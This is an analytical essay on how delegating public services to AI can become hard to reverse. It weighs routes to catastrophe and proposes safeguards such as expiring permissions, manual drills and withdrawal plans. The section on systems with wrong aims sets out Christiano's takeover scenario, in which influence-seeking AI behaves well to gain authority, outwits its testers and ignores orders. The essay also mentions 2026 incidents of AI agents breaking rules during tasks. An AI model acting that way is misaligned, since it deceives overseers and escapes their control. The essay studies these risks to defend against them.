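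## Whether accumulated authority could lead to catastrophe

An arrangement that is very hard to end leads to catastrophe only if something else also goes wrong. The example region could keep its four-sector AI system for 30 years because withdrawal costs 70 million, complain about the vendor's prices throughout, and never run short of water.

Most disasters are temporary, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three outcomes that would be permanent: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to influence civilisation's long-term course. A blackout that killed hundreds of people and ended within a week would be none of these. The paper points out that delegation alone doesn't mean people are disempowered, because they may still have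 the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The table lists three routes from hard-to-reverse delegation to catastrophe, with the extra premises that each one needs.

| Route | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous failure | One fault reaches several sectors, their fallbacks fail too, and repairs take longer than people can hold out |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI replaces people across most of the economy and the state, institutions then serve people less, and resistance is too weak to stop it |
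| A system with wrong aims | Training produces such a system, tests miss it, and by the time it acts people can neither overpower it nor manage without it |

### One fault in several sectors

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software on customers' Windows computers, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The update made the software read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines began restarting repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, so all three had trouble on the same day.

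CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't easily download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that had never crashed, so they probably make the recovery look faster than it was.

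An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 lasted much longer than the fault that started it. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database errors lasted just under three hours, but other AWS services kept failing until the following afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the start. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the total at over 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected.

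No AI system with wide authority caused either outage, and engineers repaired both. The two cases are good evidence that organisations with little in common can depend on the same component without giving it much thought, but they are also evidence against the premise that such failures last. Most of the failures behind the earlier estimate of a 4.9% yearly risk across four sectors and their links would probably be repaired too.

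The harm a failure does before it is repaired depends on reserves. The region's water company used to keep two days' water in its tanks and now keeps half a day's. If a fault stopped all pumping for as long as the AWS outage lasted, the tanks would be empty for the last two and a half hours, whereas with the old reserve few customers would have noticed.

Fallbacks can also fail together. Suppose a fault stops all four of the region's sectors once every ten years, and each sector's fallback has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the fallbacks fail independently, all four will fail in one out of 10,000 such faults, or once every 100,000 years. But suppose every sector calls in its off-duty staff by mobile phone, and the fault has a 5% chance of also taking down the phone network. The region would then lose all four sectors and all four fallbacks about once every 200 years.

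Even that would be a regional disaster, since neighbouring regions could send engineers and water tankers. The fault would threaten civilisation only if it hit most regions at once, outlasted their reserves, and left survivors unable to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that humanity could go extinct has to explain why none of them could adapt. Of the three routes, simultaneous failure has the best evidence that it could cause a serious disaster, but none of that evidence suggests the damage would be permanent.

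### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could become permanent without any fault. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this.

Their next premise is that these institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and partly because institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and not to provoke them too far. If the example region's mayor wanted the water company to cut off a district that voted against her, she would know that an engineer could refuse. If an AI system controlled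 the valves, she might not have to ask anybody.

The next step in the argument is that AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might do those as well. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind their rivals. Employers would also stop training people for work they expected to automate, which would make automation harder to avoid.

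AI could also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. Christiano's *What failure looks like* makes a similar argument about easily measured goals. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than preventing crime. If the region's council rewards its water system for reducing complaints, the easiest way to do so may be to make complaining harder. People can fix such a measure at first, but Christiano expects the whole arrangement to eventually become too complex for them to correct.

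The last premise is that trouble in one institution weakens resistance in the others. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If AI took most jobs, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely more on payments from a state that had less need of their taxes.

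Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up rich but with no influence over anything important. They also see a more severe possibility, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford what they need to live.

States that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, which gives some support to the premise that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Norway is a partial counterexample. It stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and still taxes its people heavily. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since most no longer work and governments look after them anyway, partly because they vote. But their protection may depend on workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a society in which hardly anybody worked would have no such group.

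The example region is far from such a catastrophe. Its council has delegated four services but still needs its residents' taxes and votes. This route could end in catastrophe only if AI replaced people in most of the economy, and small delegations by many regions would be just part of that change.

### Damage that builds up until a shock

The accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes also builds gradually, but it ends in a sudden collapse from which society can't recover. In her 2040 scenario, years of manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, job losses and rights abuses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't coordinate because nobody trusts them or each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

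A strong society might survive the same attack, so everything depends on whether the earlier damage accumulates or heals. A simple model makes this clearer. Let $x_t$ be the accumulated damage in year $t$, $d$ the new damage each year and $\rho$ the share of existing damage that people repair each year:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,x_t + d$$

The damage levels off when repairs match new harm, at $x = d/\rho$. If AI adds $d = 2$ units of damage each year and the society repairs a share $\rho = 0.2$ of the total, the damage settles at 10. If a shock causes collapse only when the damage is above 30, the society is safe from that shock indefinitely, even though AI does new harm every year. But if the repaired share then falls to 5%, the damage rises towards 40 and passes 30 in the 22nd year.

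Steady harm therefore leads to catastrophe only if the capacity to repair it is low or declines. Kasirzadeh argues that this capacity would decline as disruptions interact. Delegation could contribute to the decline. The region's water company, for example, lost some of its capacity for repair when it let its schedulers go.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim about speed but is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The same connections also spread vaccines and money, and most economies recovered within a few years.

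Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that a realistic model has to be complex, and that the complexity is a reason to monitor for early warning signs. She leaves the thresholds for later research, so a government cannot yet use the hypothesis to tell whether it is close to one.

### A system with the wrong aims

In the second part of his essay, Christiano considers systems that would use their authority against people. Developers train an AI system by searching through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. Some of these behaviors may be "influence-seeking", meaning they tend to increase the system's own influence. They would score well in training because doing a task well is a good way to gain influence.

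This undermines the reasoning that a good record earns more authority. By Bayes' rule, a clean record changes the odds that a system has wrong aims as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

If a system with wrong aims behaves perfectly for as long as that brings it influence, both kinds are equally likely to have a clean record, and the first fraction on the right is 1. A council that starts out thinking there is a 1% chance the system has wrong aims should still think so after 1,000 or 30,000 clean days.

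Tests might catch such a system, but Christiano argues that they work only while the tester has some advantage in knowledge. If people can no longer keep up, they have to automate the testing, and training could produce influence-seeking testers for the same reasons.

On his account, these systems behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. After that, they gain more from such a breakdown than from continuing to behave well. He thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and discover that their means of responding don't follow orders either.

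Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He found it somewhat reassuring that developers modify systems gradually, because they may arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that this route to catastrophe also requires AI systems to control or create military power that people couldn't defeat. A system that runs pumps has no such power, and a few engineers could disconnect it in an afternoon.

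Christiano's later remarks suggest how that might change. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by then mostly AI systems, would oppose the attempt.

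The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, support only part of this route. They show that an agent can act against organisations that delegated nothing to it, and that its operator may fail to contain it. But the agents may have broken rules because that was the quickest way to finish a task, so the incidents don't show that any agent was seeking lasting influence. The agents also hadn't spent years running an essential public service. A system that behaved well in order to gain authority would not appear in incident reports, so we can't use these incidents to judge how common such systems are, or whether any exist.

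### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and treat the public as onlookers. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

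Fear of what AI might become could also change how it develops. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves caused by expecting a technological breakthrough. If enough people act on a prediction of disempowerment, that prediction may never come true.

This is an objection to the premise that resistance is too weak to stop the process. In the model of accumulated damage, people would repair a larger share of the damage as it grows. If that share rose from 5% back to only 10%, the damage would level off at 20 and the shock would not cause collapse.

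Jedlička is right that the scenarios include little about how people would organise, but he overstates the case when he writes that they contain no opposing feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, and argue that competition would weaken these. *What failure looks like* predicts popular movements for reform, but expects them to be badly aimed.

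The historical examples also support the other side. Jedlička himself says the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Later labour movements won much more, largely because employers needed workers and a strike could stop production. The Hollywood writers had that power too. Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will lose this power, so past victories are weak evidence about a world in which employers no longer need the strikers.

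People also need a grievance before they resist. They may protest job losses, but few will protest because reservoirs run on an automatic schedule. Jedlička also expects some groups to defend AI, such as workers whose income depends on it and people who have grown attached to AI companions.

He has a better argument against the claim that disempowerment would be global. The EU, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds and for different purposes. A country that kept people in charge could show others what they had lost and help them recover it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such a country would give up economic gains, and power would shift to states whose people had less say. Whether this would happen depends on the size of the loss. A country might accept falling 2% behind, but if it fell much further it might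 not be able to defend itself.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people might lose control permanently even if they lived in peace with AI. He concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than the scenarios allow. That makes any one path less likely, but it doesn't show that a bad ending is unlikely overall.

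### Is adoption slow enough to correct?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what an AI model can do matters less than what organisations let it do. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical work to adopt AI slowly too, partly because mistakes there can do so much harm. One of their examples is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but an outside study found it missed about two-thirds of cases.

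On this view, organisations discover a system's faults while its authority is still small. All three routes assume the opposite, that systems gain wide authority over dangerous work before people have learned how they fail. Driverless cars fit this view. In October 2023, a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis a little over a year later.

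AI adoption has sometimes been fast even in sensitive uses. The Pentagon came to depend on Claude within about two years. It could still replace the model within months, which is roughly the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but most of the work stayed with AI.

Slow adoption gives people time to correct errors they can see. Newspapers report a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, but not the gradual loss of schedulers who know which valve sticks. A company that adopts AI over ten years may lose those people more completely than one that takes two, because more of them will have retired. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the worry that badly tested systems will spread suddenly, but a weaker one to the worry that systems will accumulate authority slowly through good service.

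### Do rival systems protect people?

If many firms supply AI systems, no single fault or system with wrong aims should be able to reach everything. The CrowdStrike outage supports this, because computers running other companies' security software kept working. Christiano himself writes that patterns which expand their own influence tend to dominate a complex system unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold them back.

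Rivals protect against this only to the extent that they differ from one another. Vendors that share an AI model offer little protection, and even different models can all fail at once if they run in the same data centre. Rivals could also act together. Another commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that AI systems might coordinate far more easily than people do, for instance by merging their goals, and Christiano agreed that this would make the danger worse.

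Competition between AI suppliers doesn't protect against a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms and states to replace people, so ten rival suppliers might create more pressure than one. A region that splits its four sectors between unrelated vendors lowers the risk that they fail at the same time, but it still ends up with nobody who can schedule a pump.

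### The cost of saying no

Refusing useful automation can also kill people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, in the RAND Corporation report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver. In many of their scenarios, this saved hundreds of thousands more lives over the following decades than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. These are model estimates that depend on how fast the cars improve, but the reasoning applies to any task that people do badly.

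This objection is to the step from "this could end in catastrophe" to "we should not delegate", not to the premises of any of the three routes. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept it, since they say limits on AI often sacrifice something valuable, and that people will work harder to get around a limit the more they lose by obeying it.

Suppose that keeping AI out of hospital logistics in the example region would cause three deaths a year, because supplies would arrive late and hospitals would have less money for care. Suppose also that a combined failure would kill 1,000 people. Refusing to extend AI to logistics would then save lives overall only if the extension raised the yearly chance of such a failure by more than 0.3 percentage points, or about one extra failure every 333 years. By the rule of three, the region would need about 1,000 years without a failure to show that the risk was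 lower than that. The three deaths a year are much easier to count, so a council that considers only what it can count will always approve the extension.

The comparison is harder still if the loss would be permanent. Some philosophers would count all the future generations who would never live, or never govern themselves, which would make even a tiny chance of catastrophe outweigh three lives a year. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such tiny chances, and that the same reasoning could justify refusing almost any powerful technology, including ones that would have prevented another catastrophe. The two sides have less reason to disagree about keeping the spare water tanks, because that protects people and keeps most of the benefit of automation.

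## How delegation can be kept reversible

Delegation becomes hard to reverse for several reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. If the example region's water company had kept its spare tanks, it would have had two days to take over the pumps by hand, but it would still have needed somebody who knew how to schedule them.

| What makes withdrawal hard | Safeguard |
|---|---|
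| Permissions outlast the reason for them | Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them |
| Authority grows through steps and links that nobody reviews | Separate approval for each sector and each link |
| People leave or lose the skill | Regular operation without the system |
| Only one vendor can do the work | A second supplier |
| Nobody counted the reversal cost in advance | A withdrawal plan with a price |
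| One system runs many linked sectors | A limit on linked sectors per system or model |

### Permissions that expire

A system normally keeps a permission until somebody takes it away, but a permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. An expiry date would have ended the grid system's emergency access to the pumps after the drought, even if everyone had forgotten about it. The main drawback is the time people spend on renewals.

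Legislatures have long used sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 widened the government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, sometimes for only a few months.

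Expiry did help to force a change in June 2015. The surveillance powers lapsed, and Congress restored them a day later in a law that also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But Congress already knew about the problems with that programme when the deadline prompted it to act. Edward Snowden had exposed the programme two years earlier, and a federal appeals court had just ruled it unlawful.

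The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020, because the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on the terms of renewal. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse, and could use older, narrower powers in new ones. A water company might have nothing to fall back on. In December 2018 a software certificate expired in Ericsson equipment used by the British phone network O2, and about 32 million people lost mobile data for most of a day.

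A council that fears such an outage will renew the permission, however badly the system performs. In the example region's fourth year, letting the electricity permission lapse would cost 25 million, while renewing it would take an afternoon. Expiry is therefore useful for ending forgotten permissions, but unless a fallback is ready, it can't end one that the region relies on. Expiry also requires people to do the reviews. Texas has a permanent commission that reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and the state has abolished roughly 40 of them since 1977. Several other states dropped laws requiring similar reviews because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

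### Approval for each sector and each link

The region's council never voted on whether one system should run everything. Requiring separate approval for each sector and each link between sectors would make the council examine the links too, though it wouldn't guarantee a vote on that larger question. Adding traffic signals in the third year would take three decisions, one on the signals and one each on their links to electricity and water. Approving all four sectors and their links would take ten. The council could also approve a sector but restrict a link, for example by letting the grid system warn the signals of a power cut but not change their timing.

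Approval becomes a formality when too few people are available to do it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

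The US tax agency, the IRS, has had similar gaps. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that auditors looked at five high-impact AI uses that help the agency choose its cases and found that two had no documented impact assessment. If the example region couldn't find people to assess four sectors, it would be unlikely to assess six links too.

### Running the service without the system

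Regular manual operation is the only safeguard in the table that directly preserves people's ability to do the work. The water company might disconnect the AI system for one day a month and have its own staff plan and run the pumping. It would have to keep those staff on the payroll and accept a less efficient schedule that day.

The best evidence on how practice affects skill comes from airline pilots. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

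*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually does, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Water company staff might likewise remember how to start a pump but struggle to plan tomorrow's pumping, so a drill has to include the planning.

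Encouraging people to practice manual skills isn't enough if nobody records whether they do. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

Power grids have firmer rules. North American standards require grid operators to have a plan for restarting after a blackout, train their control-room staff on it every year, and test the generators that can start without outside power at least once every three years. Being able to operate the grid by hand helped Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers, restoring power within about six hours.

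A drill on a mild day may still give false comfort. In the February 2021 freeze, the Texas grid came within minutes of a total blackout. More than half of the 28 generators meant to restart the grid after a blackout had trouble during the storm. If the region always holds its water drill on a quiet spring Sunday, it won't learn whether its staff could manage a heatwave.

Budget cuts are a more ordinary threat. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that description to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. The official was talking about supervising AI, but a department that can't afford supervisors is unlikely to pay for people to practise doing the work without AI.

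### A second supplier

A second supplier protects a customer whose vendor raises prices, lowers quality or goes out of business. Having other suppliers helped the Pentagon, which already had contracts with providers of rival models when it removed Claude.

Low introductory prices make this protection more important. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that federal agencies have relied heavily on trials and discounts. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects their use of AI to slow markedly as they start paying full price. If agencies can cut back when the price rises, they aren't yet locked in. The example region's water company couldn't, because its pumps have to run whatever the vendor charges.

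At the prices used earlier, buying water from a separate vendor would cost the region 8 million instead of 4 million. A cheaper option is to keep the data in a format that a rival vendor can read, and to test the connection once a year. Neither option restores human skill, and a region with two excellent suppliers may see less reason to pay for manual drills.

### A price for going back

Before extending its use of a system, a council can require a withdrawal plan that states who would take the work back, how long that would take and what it would cost. The council then has to consider the cost of reversal while it can still say no. Writing a plan costs little compared with setting aside the money to carry it out. US regulators require owners of nuclear power stations to do both. Before a plant operates, its owners must show how they will pay to dismantle it.

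Withdrawal plans can be inadequate or go unused, as they have in banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest US banks have had to plan for their own orderly bankruptcy. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready for winding it down, but they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. A council with a failing AI system might similarly turn to another vendor instead of carrying out its withdrawal plan.

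New US purchasing rules address part of the problem. Since 19 October 2026, GSA, the federal buying agency, has included a standard clause in new contracts for language models that handle government data. The clause covers data portability and exit planning, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports.

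If the government ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the clause caps the contractor's share of decommissioning costs at 25% of the order. For the region's 10 million electricity contract, the cap would be 2.5 million. Taking electricity back would cost at least 10 million, so the region would have to pay most of it. Because that cost grows as the system takes on more sectors, the council also has to update its withdrawal plan with every extension.

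### A limit on linked sectors

Limiting how many linked sectors one system may run reduces the part of the reversal cost that comes from the links. Suppose the region allowed two sectors per system and gave electricity and water to one vendor and traffic and hospitals to another. If the two systems exchanged data through open connections that the region's staff could also use, taking back all four sectors would cost 50 million instead of 70 million, and taking back electricity alone would cost 15 million instead of 25 million. But the region would pay another 4 million for components the sectors could have shared and lose some of the gains from joint planning.

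Choosing which sectors to pair involves a compromise. Pairing electricity with water keeps the ability to stop the pumps within seconds when a power station fails, but it also exposes both to the same fault.

There is little direct evidence on limits to how much can depend on one AI system. Under a comparable rule in banking, a bank may not normally risk more than 25% of its core capital on one borrower. Borrowers that depend on each other count as one, because otherwise a company could avoid the limit by borrowing through ten subsidiaries. A limit on AI needs a similar provision, so that two vendors using the same model count as one system. The limit also has to be set early, since a region that already has four sectors on one system would have to pay to separate them.

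### What current rules and proposals cover

The White House Office of Management and Budget has told US federal agencies when to stop using an AI system. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices such as testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and, where practicable, a fail-safe. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" its use.

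The memorandum was still in force in autumn 2026. The federal personnel office applied it to hiring in August, and auditors at the IRS used it as their standard. On 29 September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But they don't have to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

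Federal agencies stopped some AI systems when a one-year risk management deadline passed in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and kept 90 in operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

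Other agencies reclassified some of their AI uses. The Energy Department, for example, relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The change may have been correct, but agencies classify their own systems, and the exemption gives them a reason to choose the lower category.

The Office of Personnel Management has a sensible test for whether an AI hiring tool has real authority, even if officials formally make the decisions. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, a tool counts as high-impact if officials approve its output without independently reviewing the applicant's record. To apply the test honestly, an agency has to know whether its officials still review the records when they are busy.

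An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers were rare in April, but the more an agency depends on a system, the more easily it can argue that a requirement would impede its operations. OMB requires the officer to recertify each waiver every year. The impact assessment must cover direct costs and expected savings, but OMB doesn't list the cost of going back to working without the system. OMB also asks agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses, which would make the region's later extensions easier than its first.

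Government officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have formed the Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. In *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, they warn that AI's capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe. They want to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. These are the members' own views and don't bind any government.

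In Google DeepMind's framework of February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of each task and call for stricter controls on tasks whose effects can't be undone, such as deleting a database. They also recommend agreeing in advance on compensation for cancelled tasks and keeping the ability to switch agents mid-task. They warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes failures more likely to coincide.

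If a water company applied these controls one task at a time, it would approve every pumping schedule and could fail to notice that the delegation as a whole is hard to end. However, the framework lets whoever delegates count preserving human skill as a goal, so the company could give its staff some of the work for that reason.

### The decision on traffic signals

In its third year, the example region considers adding traffic signals to a system that already runs electricity and water. Its traffic engineers still run the signals, so the signals have a good fallback on the day of the vote. The council needs to know whether that fallback will last, and whether electricity and water still have one.

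| What the council asks for | Satisfactory answer | If the answer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Results of running electricity and water without the system | Staff ran each for a full day in the past year, including a busy period | Stop the extension |
| A fallback for the signals | Every junction stores fixed timings, and named engineers keep them up to date | Add it before the system starts |
| The price of taking the signals back | A costed plan that includes the links | Postpone the vote |
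| An end date | Permission ends after two years, and the signals return to fixed timings | Change the contract |
| Permission for each link | A list of what each system may tell the signals to do | Extend without the link |
| The model behind each product | Electricity, water and traffic don't all depend on one model | Choose another product |

Failure in the first row should stop the extension, even if every other answer is good. The council can fix most other failures by changing a contract or choosing another product, but neither would give it experienced pump schedulers. If it went ahead anyway, taking back electricity would cost 20 million instead of 15 million, and one fault could stop the signals on a day when nobody could run the power supply by hand.

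The example region would probably fail this test, because its electricity department let most of its schedulers go after the first year. If the council waited a year while the department rebuilt a small team, it would lose up to 6 million in savings from the signals, which is less than two more sectors would add to the cost of reversal.

Suppose that the region passes, and that a yearly fallback drill for the signals costs 1 million, including the engineers it has to keep. The saving falls from 6 million to 5 million. With $f$ for the yearly cost of the drill, the earlier test of whether an extension pays becomes

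$$Ts > K + T(r+f)$$

Over five years, the signals save 30 million. Connecting them costs 4 million, and the ten extra reviewers and the drill together cost 9 million, so the region gains 17 million. Without the reviewers and the drill, it would gain 26 million. The extension would break even if the signals saved 2.6 million a year.

The drill matters more for the decision to withdraw. Taking the signals back would cost 15 million: 10 million for the sector and 5 million for its link to electricity, leaving out the negligible link to the pumps. Suppose the drill cuts that cost to 5 million because the engineers are still there and in practice. By the earlier formula, and leaving the reviewers aside, withdrawal is then worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds 6 million a year, compared with 9 million without the drill. If the system turned out to do 8 million of harm a year, the council would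 withdraw it only if it had kept up the drill.

The drill costs 5 million over five years and saves 10 million if the council withdraws, so as insurance against withdrawal alone, it pays for itself only if withdrawal is more likely than not. But the engineers are also useful when the system breaks down. If the system failed for one day a year, and practised engineers reduced the damage that day from 1 million to 250,000, the net cost of the drill would fall to 1.25 million over five years, and it would pay for itself if the chance of withdrawal was at least one in eight.

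### Will careful operators lose to careless ones?

A region that pays for the reviewers and the drill keeps 4.2 million of its 6 million saving, while a neighbour that skips both keeps all of it and can cut its taxes further. If a serious failure comes only once in 30 years, the careful region may lose its factories long before a failure shows that its caution was justified. The main objection to these safeguards is that if only cautious operators adopt them, the safeguards may disappear along with those operators.

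How much a drill hurts a company depends on the sector. A drill might drive customers away from a bank, but households can't switch to another region's water company, so a drill there adds only a little to their bills.

Regulation can answer the objection if it covers all competitors. Grid operators don't fall behind by training for blackouts, because the standards require their neighbours to do the same. But this works only if the rules are binding. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for examining their use of AI. Examiners can consider whether a bank could suspend its AI, reverse harmful actions and keep critical operations going. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework adds no new requirements, so a bank that ignores it saves money. Regulators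 can also withdraw rules, as the OCC did in March when it rescinded guidelines that required large banks to plan for recovery from a crisis (OCC, 2026).

Insurance works where the operator pays for its own failures and the insurer can estimate them. If a signal failure costs 100 million and happens once every 50 years, a fair premium is 2 million a year. A drill that halves the damage should lower the premium by 1 million a year, which covers the cost of the drill. Insurers have done something similar since the 19th century, when Hartford Steam Boiler began inspecting the boilers it insured. Insurers are less willing to cover failures that hit all their customers at once. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most catastrophic state-backed attacks. An AI fault that stopped power and water in 50 regions on the same day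 would pose the same problem.

Purchasing rules can help because every bidder faces the same terms, so a vendor that builds in human oversight doesn't lose the contract to one that leaves it out. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the GSA clause requires vendors to supply commercially reasonable means for people to oversee a model and intervene. But the clause can't make the buyer keep its own staff practiced. A national government could make regional buyers do so by paying grants only to those that pass a yearly drill.

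None of these remedies works well between rival states, which have no common regulator, insurer or customer. An army that gave up speed to keep its analysts in practice would need to trust that its enemies were doing the same, or accept the disadvantage.
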